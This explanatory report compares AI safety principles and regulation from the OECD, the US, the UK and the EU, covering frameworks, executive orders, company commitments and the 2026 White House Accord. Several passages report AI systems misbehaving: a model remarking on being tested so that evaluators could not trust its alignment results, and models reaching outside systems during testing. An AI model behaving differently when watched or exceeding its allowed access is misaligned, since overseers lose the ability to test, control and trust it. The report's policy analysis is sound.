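# How the US, the UK, the EU and other governments differ on AI safety principles

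## What are AI safety principles, and how binding are they?

AI safety principles are public statements, by governments or organisations of governments, about how people should build and use artificial intelligence so that it does not cause harm. Most are short, and a typical list calls for AI that is fair, understandable and reliable, and for somebody to be answerable when it goes wrong. Governments have produced such texts quickly. In 2017 only a few countries had a national AI strategy. By January 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2024), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, had counted 1,020 AI policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions.

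Governments agree on much of the wording of AI safety principles, but they differ on which harms to prioritize and whether compliance is mandatory. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all changed their approaches during 2026.

### Three aims that official texts mix

In official documents, "safety" can refer to any of three aims. The first, ethics and rights, concerns how AI-assisted decisions affect people, such as whether a hiring tool ranks women lower or whether a rejected applicant can find out why. The second, safety in the narrower sense, concerns systems that fail or escape human control. The hiring tool might wrongly report a gap in someone's career, and a more capable system with access to a company's computers might take steps nobody asked for and be hard to stop. The third, security, concerns people who mean harm, such as criminals who use a model to write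 malicious code or a hostile state that steals the model.

Official texts seldom separate safety from related aims such as security. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has a single principle for "robustness, security and safety". The White House's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, listed eight guiding principles. The first called for AI that is "safe and secure" and came just after a passage about harnessing AI for justice and opportunity. In June 2026, the White House replaced this approach to advanced models with *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a much narrower order whose special provisions apply to a model only because of its capabilities in cyberattack and cyberdefence.

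*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines a system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. It uses "security" only for resistance to technical interference, such as a cyberattack on the system or a leak of its source code. Under these definitions, a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network is a safety problem, whereas the White House treats the same case as a security problem.

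The distinction matters because a measure that serves one aim may do nothing for another. A label on an AI-generated picture protects viewers from deception but doesn't make the model less useful to a hacker. The aims can also conflict, so two governments could endorse the same principles and still adopt opposite policies on open models. The OECD encourages governments to support open-source tools and open datasets, partly to reduce harmful bias. But the *International AI Safety Report* warns that once developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, they cannot recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

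### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD adopted its Recommendation on 22 May 2019 and describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, civil society and universities had prepared the ground over four meetings. The text has five recommendations for governments, on matters such as research funding and job training, and five "values-based" principles for everyone who develops or operates AI:

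- *Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.* AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequalities.
- *Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.* Developers and operators should respect these throughout a system's life and keep a capacity for human oversight.
- *Transparency and explainability.* People should know when they are dealing with AI, and those whom it harms should have the information to challenge its output.
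- *Robustness, security and safety.* Systems should work properly in normal use, in foreseeable misuse and in adverse conditions, without unreasonable risk.
- *Accountability.* Developers and operators should answer for how a system works, keep its data and decisions traceable, and manage risk at each stage.

The OECD has revised its AI principles twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system to cover generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In May 2024 it added language on misinformation, intentional misuse and environmental sustainability. It also added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, which is closer to what safety researchers worry about.

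The OECD principles are not legally binding. The OECD can adopt Decisions, which bind its members, but it chose a Recommendation, which carries a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best to follow it. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where technically feasible" also recur through the principles, leaving even a government acting in good faith much to decide for itself.

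Forty-two countries initially adopted the OECD's AI principles, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They were the OECD's 36 members at the time and six partners, including Brazil and Argentina. The OECD now counts 47 adherents, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and most EU countries, all of which are OECD members. China was not an adherent at the end of 2023, but it belongs to the G20, whose leaders in June 2019 welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's.

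This text became a common vocabulary partly because it came early, when few governments had wording of their own. It also supplied a definition that lawmakers could copy: an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The EU used the updated definition in its AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, used it in its AI convention. Governments also have an incentive to adhere to the principles. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, new members of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, must do so. The principles are also easy to endorse, because a government can sign without changing any law.

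The evidence of influence needs some caution because it comes mostly from the OECD itself, which relies on what governments report about their own policies. There is convincing evidence that the wording has spread, but much weaker evidence that companies build AI differently as a result.

### From principle to licence

Principles are the weakest of seven kinds of instrument that governments and companies use. Guidance is a step stronger. In it, an authority explains how it thinks people should meet a goal or a rule. For example, the European Commission adopted guidelines on the AI Act's transparency duties on 20 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by the law firm COBALT. A technical standard turns a goal into a specification that engineers can build to and auditors can check. Organizations other than governments can also write standards. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*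 (Du, 2025) compares EU, US and Chinese rules with the cross-border ethical standards of the IEEE, a professional association of engineers.

A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company. For example, in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and others agreed to give the US government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. A code of practice sets out in more detail what its signatories will do, and often shows them a way to meet a legal obligation. A statutory duty is an obligation that legislation imposes, with consequences for a breach.

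Under a licence requirement, a company may not act until an authority gives permission. The White House expressly declined to create one for AI models in its June 2026 order. The nearest American proposal is a draft bill from a Republican and a Democrat in Congress, described in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Under the bill, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license independent organisations to audit the developers of large models.

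| Instrument | Example | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | OECD AI Principles | Nobody in law; other governments and the public can object |
| Guidance | Commission guidelines on transparency | Nobody, for departing from the guidance alone; a regulator can enforce the law behind it |
| Technical standard | IEEE ethical standards | A customer whose contract requires the standard, or a regulator where a law does |
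| Voluntary commitment | Companies' 2026 agreements on model access | No regulator can enforce the promise as such |
| Code of practice | EU code on marking AI-generated content | Nobody, for a refusal to sign; a regulator can still enforce the underlying duty |
| Statutory duty | Transparency duties in the EU AI Act | National authorities, or the Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models |
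| Licence | Proposed US licences for AI auditors | The licensing body, which can refuse or withdraw permission |

The ranking is only a rough guide, because an instrument's force also depends on whether a law backs it. The EU's code on marking AI-generated content is voluntary, but Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have endorsed it as an adequate way to comply with the AI Act. A company that ignores the code must still comply with the Act some other way, while one that withdraws from a purely voluntary agreement on model access has no such duty.

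A binding rule can be less strict than a voluntary one. A law may require only a line of text on a screen, while a voluntary agreement may give government testers access to an unreleased model. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the American draft bill is more onerous than the EU's rules on safety checks, because it would require an independent assessment, whereas the EU allows a manufacturer to declare for itself that its product conforms.

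### Transparency as advice and as law

Under the OECD's transparency principle, a company that offers a customer-service chatbot in London and Paris should make people aware that they are dealing with AI. In the United Kingdom, this is only advice as far as AI-specific rules go. The government's cross-sector principles reflect the OECD's, but no AI statute makes them binding on the company.

In France the company has a legal duty under Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that the article applies whatever the system's risk class. Providers must tell users that they are interacting with an AI system, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Providers of systems placed on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, according to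 Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

Transparency also became a narrower idea when it was written into law. The OECD's version includes, where feasible, plain information about the factors and logic behind a decision, so that a person can contest it. A notice telling people they are talking to an AI doesn't enable them to do that. Two governments may therefore both report that they have put transparency into practice and mean quite different things.

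### Terms for the most capable models

The OECD's principles cover every AI system. Many newer rules single out the most capable ones and depend on a few technical terms. A *model* is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A *system* is a model plus the parts that make it usable, such as a chat interface and content filters.

In EU law, a *general-purpose AI model* is one that can do many different tasks and that developers can build into many products. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given time, so a model can lose that status as better ones appear. Lawmakers therefore need a test for which developers or models a rule covers. Some use the developer's size, while others use capability. The June 2026 order, for example, defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold in a classified benchmarking process. The director of the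 National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and outsiders cannot readily check that decision.

Another option is a *compute threshold*, which applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set number of calculations. Developers can count calculations, while new abilities sometimes appear unpredictably. However, the *International AI Safety Report* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from extra computing power used while a model works on an answer. A threshold based on training alone does not count that extra computing power.

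*Systemic risk* means different things in different documents. In EU law, it is a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term for the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as lost jobs or weakened critical thinking.

*Pre-release testing* is the examination of a model by a government body or outside evaluator before the public can use it. Under the June 2026 order, developers may voluntarily give the US government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use, and some models recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites Apollo Research's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude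 4.6, in which the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo concluded its results could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

In that sentence, *alignment* is the technical term for making an AI system act in line with intended behaviour, goals and values. Diplomats also use the word for governments bringing their positions together. The *Singapore Consensus* uses both senses. Its glossary defines the technical one, and its introduction refers to companies and nations having incentives to "find alignment". "International agreement" is a clearer term for governments holding compatible rules or principles, and using it reserves "alignment" for the technical sense.

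## What did the United States recommend between 2019 and 2024?

Between 2019 and 2024, the US federal government mostly gave advice and relied on promises from companies. The main exception was a reporting requirement for developers of very large models, which President Joe Biden created by executive order in October 2023. It lasted less than 15 months. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it.

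### Restraint before 2025

The first Trump administration set out its AI policy in February 2019 in the executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order aimed to keep the United States ahead in AI research and use, partly by lowering barriers to testing and deployment. It also called for building public trust and protecting civil liberties and privacy, but it placed no duties on companies. It directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews agencies' regulations for the White House, to write guidance for regulators. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance, to plan the government's role in setting AI standards.

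OMB's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020) came out that November, some 15 months late. It told agencies to consider a new rule only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary, and to avoid a "precautionary approach" that would hold AI to an impossibly high standard. OMB wanted regulators to compare an AI system with whatever it replaced. For instance, if a lending model discriminated less than the loan officers it replaced, a regulator should presumably allow it, even if some of its decisions were still unfair.

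OMB's ten principles included fairness, disclosure, and safety and security, so much of the vocabulary matches the OECD's. The guidance differs in its default approach to regulation. When an agency saw a risk but could not justify a rule, OMB suggested policy statements, pilot programmes and exemptions from existing regulations. It also raised the possibility of agencies using their powers against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative" state laws, an idea that returned in 2025.

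Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, a commentary from the Washington research institute, called the guidance reasoned but raised concerns about its long-term effect on regulation. The guidance had little time to affect regulation under the administration that wrote it, because agencies had 180 days to send OMB their plans and the deadline fell in May 2021, after Biden had taken office. The law firm Wiley observed in *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition* that new leaders would have to carry out the "relatively light touch" policy.

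### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The Biden administration's first major statement started from the person on the receiving end of an automated decision. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) has five principles:

- *Safe and effective systems.* Developers should test a system before use and monitor it afterwards, and they should be prepared not to deploy it or to withdraw it.
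- *Algorithmic discrimination protections.* A system should not put people at an unjustified disadvantage because of race, sex, age, disability or another characteristic that the law protects.
- *Data privacy.* Organisations should collect only the data they strictly need and should respect people's decisions about its use.
- *Notice and explanation.* People should know that an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
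- *Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.* People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can put a mistake right.

The Blueprint covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, including credit, housing, jobs and health care. It includes simple systems because even a basic scoring formula can shut someone out of a loan. The White House deliberately emphasised civil rights. Its announcement, also titled *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), argued that biased algorithms were threatening the rights of millions and hurting historically marginalised communities. The law firm Akin Gump, in *White House Reveals Long-Anticipated 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2022), described this focus on harms as a change from earlier federal guidance.

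Despite its name, the Blueprint created no rights. According to its legal disclaimer, it is non-binding, is not US government policy and does not require anyone, including federal agencies, to comply. If a bank's model unfairly refused someone, that person could not sue under the Blueprint, although existing civil-rights law might help. According to Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022), officials expected agencies to act sector by sector, with the housing department, for example, investigating algorithmic discrimination in housing. The department would have to use its existing powers to do so.

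### The NIST framework

A bank following the Blueprint still needed a way to check whether its model was fair or safe. Congress had called for one in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023. The framework is voluntary and applies to organisations of any size in any sector. NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be.

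The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, because a model that gives wrong answers is not worth trusting even if it protects privacy and its decisions are well explained. It also separates three ideas that people often merge: transparency (what happened in a system), explainability (how the system reached a decision), and interpretability (why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user).

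The characteristics can conflict. The most accurate model may be the hardest to interpret, and techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data is sparse. NIST does not rank the characteristics, but leaves each organisation to balance them for its own setting and justify its choice openly.

The practical part of the document, which NIST also publishes separately as *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. These contain 19 categories and 72 more detailed outcomes. An organisation may adopt only some of them, as they are not a checklist, but most users would start with govern and then map. As a hypothetical example of how the functions fit together, a bank plans to use a model that predicts whether applicants for personal loans will repay.

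**Govern** comes before anyone examines the model. The bank enters the model in an inventory of its AI systems and records the laws that apply, including those against discrimination in lending. It makes a named executive responsible and decides how much risk it will tolerate and how it would retire the model. If it buys the model from a supplier, it also plans what to do if the model fails.

In **Map**, the bank establishes what the model is for and whom it could hurt. It writes down that the model will assess personal loans and has not been built for mortgages or small businesses. It considers the harm each kind of error could do. A wrongful refusal harms the applicant, while a wrongful approval can harm both the bank and a borrower who falls into debt. The bank also checks data from outside firms, decides how staff will oversee the results, and consults people the model may affect. By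 the end, it should know enough to decide whether to go ahead with the model.

Under **Measure**, the bank tests the model for those concerns. To test fairness, it might run the model on past loans and find that it would have refused 10% of the men who went on to repay and 18% of the women who did. Separate tests cover accuracy, security, privacy and whether staff can explain a refusal. People who did not build the model should take part in regular assessments. The bank should also record any risk it cannot measure, such as how the model will perform for types of customer it has never served.

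In the **Manage** step, the bank acts on the results. It can reduce, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. To address the gap between men and women, it might retrain the model, send doubtful refusals to a loan officer or abandon the project. It should compare the model with non-AI alternatives and document the risks that remain. After launch, the bank needs an appeals process for applicants, a way to switch the model off, and continued monitoring that feeds back into the earlier steps.

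The framework does not specify whether a gap of eight percentage points is too large. NIST states that the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, so the bank could work through all four functions, record the gap and accept it, unless a law prohibited this. The framework advises organisations to stop development and deployment when a risk is unacceptable, for example when severe harm is already occurring, but leaves that judgement to them. In 2023, NIST had no evidence that the method made AI more trustworthy, and it left evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future work.

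### What the companies promised in 2023

NIST's method suited almost any AI system, but the rapid spread of chatbots turned attention to the few companies that built the most capable models. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

Two of the commitments concerned safety. First, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders *red-team* their models, or deliberately try to make them misbehave. The tests would cover help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical equipment, self-replication, and bias. Second, the companies promised to share information about dangers with one another and with governments.

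Two more promises concerned security. Companies would protect unreleased model weights from theft and leaks, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The last four were grouped under trust. Companies would help users recognise AI-generated audio and images (though not text), publish reports on what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and build AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

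The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, for which the document gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. They therefore covered no model that was already on the market when the companies signed. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, pointed out in CNAS (2023) that the commitments did not cover systems that were only as capable as GPT-4.

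In September eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), kept the eight promises but compared each new model with the same company's previous best. This made more sense for companies behind the frontier, which under the July wording could have released one improved model after another without the promise to red-team ever applying. Apple signed in July 2024.

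The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises a bridge to government action. Both texts record that the companies intend to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force.

It is hard to establish how well the companies kept their commitments, because nobody set up a way to check. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11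 companies scored zero.

These figures measure public evidence of compliance, not compliance itself. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to disclose what they did, and a company may have good reason to keep its defences against theft secret. Some signatories hardly develop models, so the promise about weights fitted them poorly. A high score does not show that the commitments changed a company's behaviour, since it may have been doing the same things before it signed. It is more certain, as Wang and colleagues argue, that the public cannot tell whether vague promises changed anything when companies are not required to disclose what they do.

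### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The order cited both the Blueprint and the NIST framework in its principle on equity and civil rights, and it made some of the companies' earlier promises mandatory.

That duty applied to developers of a *dual-use foundation model*, which the order defined as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of weights that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards for users.

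For its legal basis the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It instructed the Commerce Department to require three kinds of information from developers:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected that training from interference
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them
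- how the models performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

Commerce could set the technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, the order's own compute thresholds applied. A developer had to report any model whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, so it could cover much smaller specialised models.

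Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The order set the threshold for reporting at a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, for machines in one data centre linked by very fast connections. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 11.6 days. Real training runs would take longer because they fall short of full speed. The two thresholds allowed the government to learn who was training a very large model and who had the equipment to do so.

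The government had previously asked companies to share information. These provisions required them to, but gave Commerce no power to delay or forbid a release. Until NIST had written guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report only the relevant tests it had chosen to run.

A separate provision required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer who rented their computers to train a large model that could be useful in cyberattacks.

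Most of the order consisted of instructions to agencies, many with deadlines. These are some from its chapter on safety and security, with dates worked out from the day Biden signed it:

| Task | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports on powerful models and large clusters | Commerce | 28 January 2024 |
| Assess how AI could make critical infrastructure fail or easier to attack | Agencies that oversee infrastructure | 28 January 2024, then yearly |
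| Publish best practices for financial firms on AI-related cyber risks | Treasury | 28 March 2024 |
| Build the NIST framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure | Homeland Security | 27 April 2024 |
| Complete pilot projects using AI to find and fix flaws in government software | Defense and Homeland Security | 27 April 2024 |
| Write guidelines on safe development and red-teaming | NIST | 26 July 2024 |
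| Develop tools to test whether AI can assist nuclear, biological and other threats | Energy | 26 July 2024 |

Agencies finished some of the order's work well before its revocation. OMB published draft instructions for the government's own use of AI two days after Biden signed the order, and issued the final memorandum on 28 March 2024, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). NIST published its Generative AI Profile, which extends the framework to systems such as chatbots, on 26 July 2024, according to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* by the security company NordLayer. That was the order's deadline. In February 2024, NIST had set up the US AI Safety Institute to work on the order's priorities, and by August OpenAI and Anthropic had signed non-binding agreements to let the institute test their models, according to Jackson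 (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

Under the plan for infrastructure, voluntary guidance could have become law. Once the Department of Homeland Security had built the NIST framework into its guidelines, White House officials had 240 days to coordinate steps towards making all or part of those guidelines mandatory. If the department met its April deadline exactly, the 240 days ended on 23 December 2024, four weeks before Biden left office.

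### What outlasted the revocation

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. He did so through Executive Order 14148, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a copy of the relevant part of the US Code. Accounts often credit the revocation to a better-known order issued three days later, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The White House also credited the later order in an order of December 2025, which described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

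The instructions that depended on Biden's order lost their force, including the compute thresholds and any unfinished tasks. The Defense Production Act remained law, but the presidential instruction to use it to collect reports on AI models ended. Developers therefore no longer had to tell the federal government under the order when they trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

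The NIST framework remained in place because it was based on an act of Congress and imposed no requirements that a president needed to lift. Some state laws now cite it, and NIST is preparing a revised version. The US AI Safety Institute also continued, with a new name (CAISI) and a different emphasis.

The Blueprint had no legal force to begin with. The company commitments also remained in place, as Wang and colleagues note, because they were promises by the companies and did not depend on the order. Under their terms, they last until regulation on the same issues replaces them.

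## What has the US federal government asked of AI developers since 2025?

Since January 2025, the federal government has created no legal duty for AI developers to test advanced models or report on them. In 2025 it withdrew most of what the Biden administration had asked for. In 2026 it made two new requests, both of which companies can refuse. In June it asked for early access to models that are unusually good at hacking, and in September it asked for outside audits of companies' safety controls.

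### The turn in 2025

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made American "global AI dominance" the goal of federal policy. Officials had to suspend, revise or rescind any agency actions under Biden's order that conflicted with this goal, and the president's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. The order gave developers no instructions. The law firm Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, took the end of the earlier testing and reporting requirements as a signal of lighter regulation. The NIST framework and the government's testing institute both survived, so Axios overstated the change in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) when it described the administration's first year as the systematic dismantling of every meaningful safety effort under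 Biden.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, with three parts on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Nearly all its recommendations are for federal agencies, and many concern cutting regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. Engadget said in *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* that the plan puts few guardrails on developers.

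The plan did include some safety work. It recommended research into how models reach their outputs and how people can control them, and it assigned the Commerce Department's testers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but it did not require any company to cooperate with them. The House Science Committee (2026) noted in a hearing paper that an earlier bipartisan report had made many similar recommendations, including more work on evaluations.

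The plan also called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its risk management framework. For example, one category in the framework's govern function prioritizes workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risks. The plan did not call for removing fairness from the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, so a bank following an edited version could still compare its model's errors for men and women. NIST has not yet made the changes, so the 2023 text remains current. Because the framework is advice, the edits would not impose anything on companies.

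The conditions the administration set for AI developers in 2025 came through federal purchasing. A July order restricted government purchases of "woke" AI, meaning systems that distort their answers in favour of what Engadget quotes as "ideological dogmas such as DEI". The order did not bind companies that sold nothing to the government.

### Claude Mythos and the draft order

The administration's position shifted after April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the model had identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. A program's makers do not yet know about these flaws, so an attacker with a similar model could exploit them before they were fixed. According to Prairie Public's *Trump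 signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, the announcement alarmed officials in Washington and the technology industry.

Officials first considered a much stricter order than the one Trump signed on 2 June. An early draft would have made review before release mandatory, Tom's Hardware reports. In May, Politico reported that companies might need a government "green light" to release advanced models, according to the Miami Herald. A later version gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. The White House called off a signing ceremony planned for 21 May, and Trump explained that he worried the order would weaken the American lead while China was competing hard. The signed version cut the review period to 30 days.

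IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* cites a Politico report in which anonymous officials described three camps in the administration. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, favoured innovation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos because foreign adversaries could turn them into weapons. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at their models. The final order closely matches the position the officials ascribed to Wiles and Bessent.

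### How the June order works

Executive Order 14409 gave a group of agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a testing process. The text issued by the White House provides for these steps:

1. *Benchmark.* The agencies develop a classified way of measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model".
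2. *Enquiry.* A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing would qualify.
3. *Designation.* The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.
4. *Access.* The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The government must protect the company's secrets and intellectual property.
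5. *Trusted partners.* The developer and the government together choose who else gets early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, although some news reports, including Prairie Public's, say they end with public release. A company that plans to give a covered model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October could therefore open it to the government on 1 September. The order sets no timetable for the public release that follows, so the government could have the model for much longer than 30 days before the public does.

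The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot use that section to block a release, even if the tests go badly. Congress could still create a licence, and a later order could replace the clause.

The order's coverage is narrow. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, although biological weapons were among the main examples in Biden's order. Axios's *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that the policy centred on cybersecurity and national security rather than wider AI safety. Sacks expected the order to be narrower still. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that he wrote that officials had agreed to apply it only to models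 with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capabilities, not to routine new versions.

The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified benchmark with the EU's AI Act, which has public criteria for classifying systems. Secrecy may be justified, since a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, but it also means that a small developer cannot work out for itself whether its model is close to the threshold.

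The order gave firm instructions only to agencies. CISA had 30 days to issue directives on protecting civilian government systems. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies would coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The order directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

It is hard to tell how much the order changed for the largest developers. Mondaq, a legal publisher, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models for security testing through CAISI. The clearest change was that the order put the NSA in charge of designation and gave CAISI no role of its own. The Commerce Department declined to discuss CAISI's omission with Axios' *AI+ Government*.

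### The unpublished framework

An official confirmed on 3 August that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework on schedule (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details before a briefing on 4 August, according to people who spoke to Semafor for *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. If so, officials did not closely follow the order, which told them to design the framework "with AI developers". Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

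On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories of ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but they wanted the standards, requirements and procedures made public. They were partly concerned that smaller and open-source developers would be at a competitive disadvantage if only the largest companies knew how the government reviews models.

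The framework was still unpublished the next day, as CBS News (2026) reported, and there was no report of its release by early December.

### The White House Accord

The next request went beyond cyber capabilities. It followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that models had reached outside systems during testing. On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI division. They agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine describes:

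- *Internal controls.* The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and whether the model gains access to computer systems in unintended ways.
- *Internal checks.* A team inside the company confirms that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- *External audit.* An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
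- *Board oversight.* An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

This resembles a company's financial audit, in which people who did not do the work report to directors who can overrule managers. It also goes beyond the 2023 commitments, which had no such outside check.

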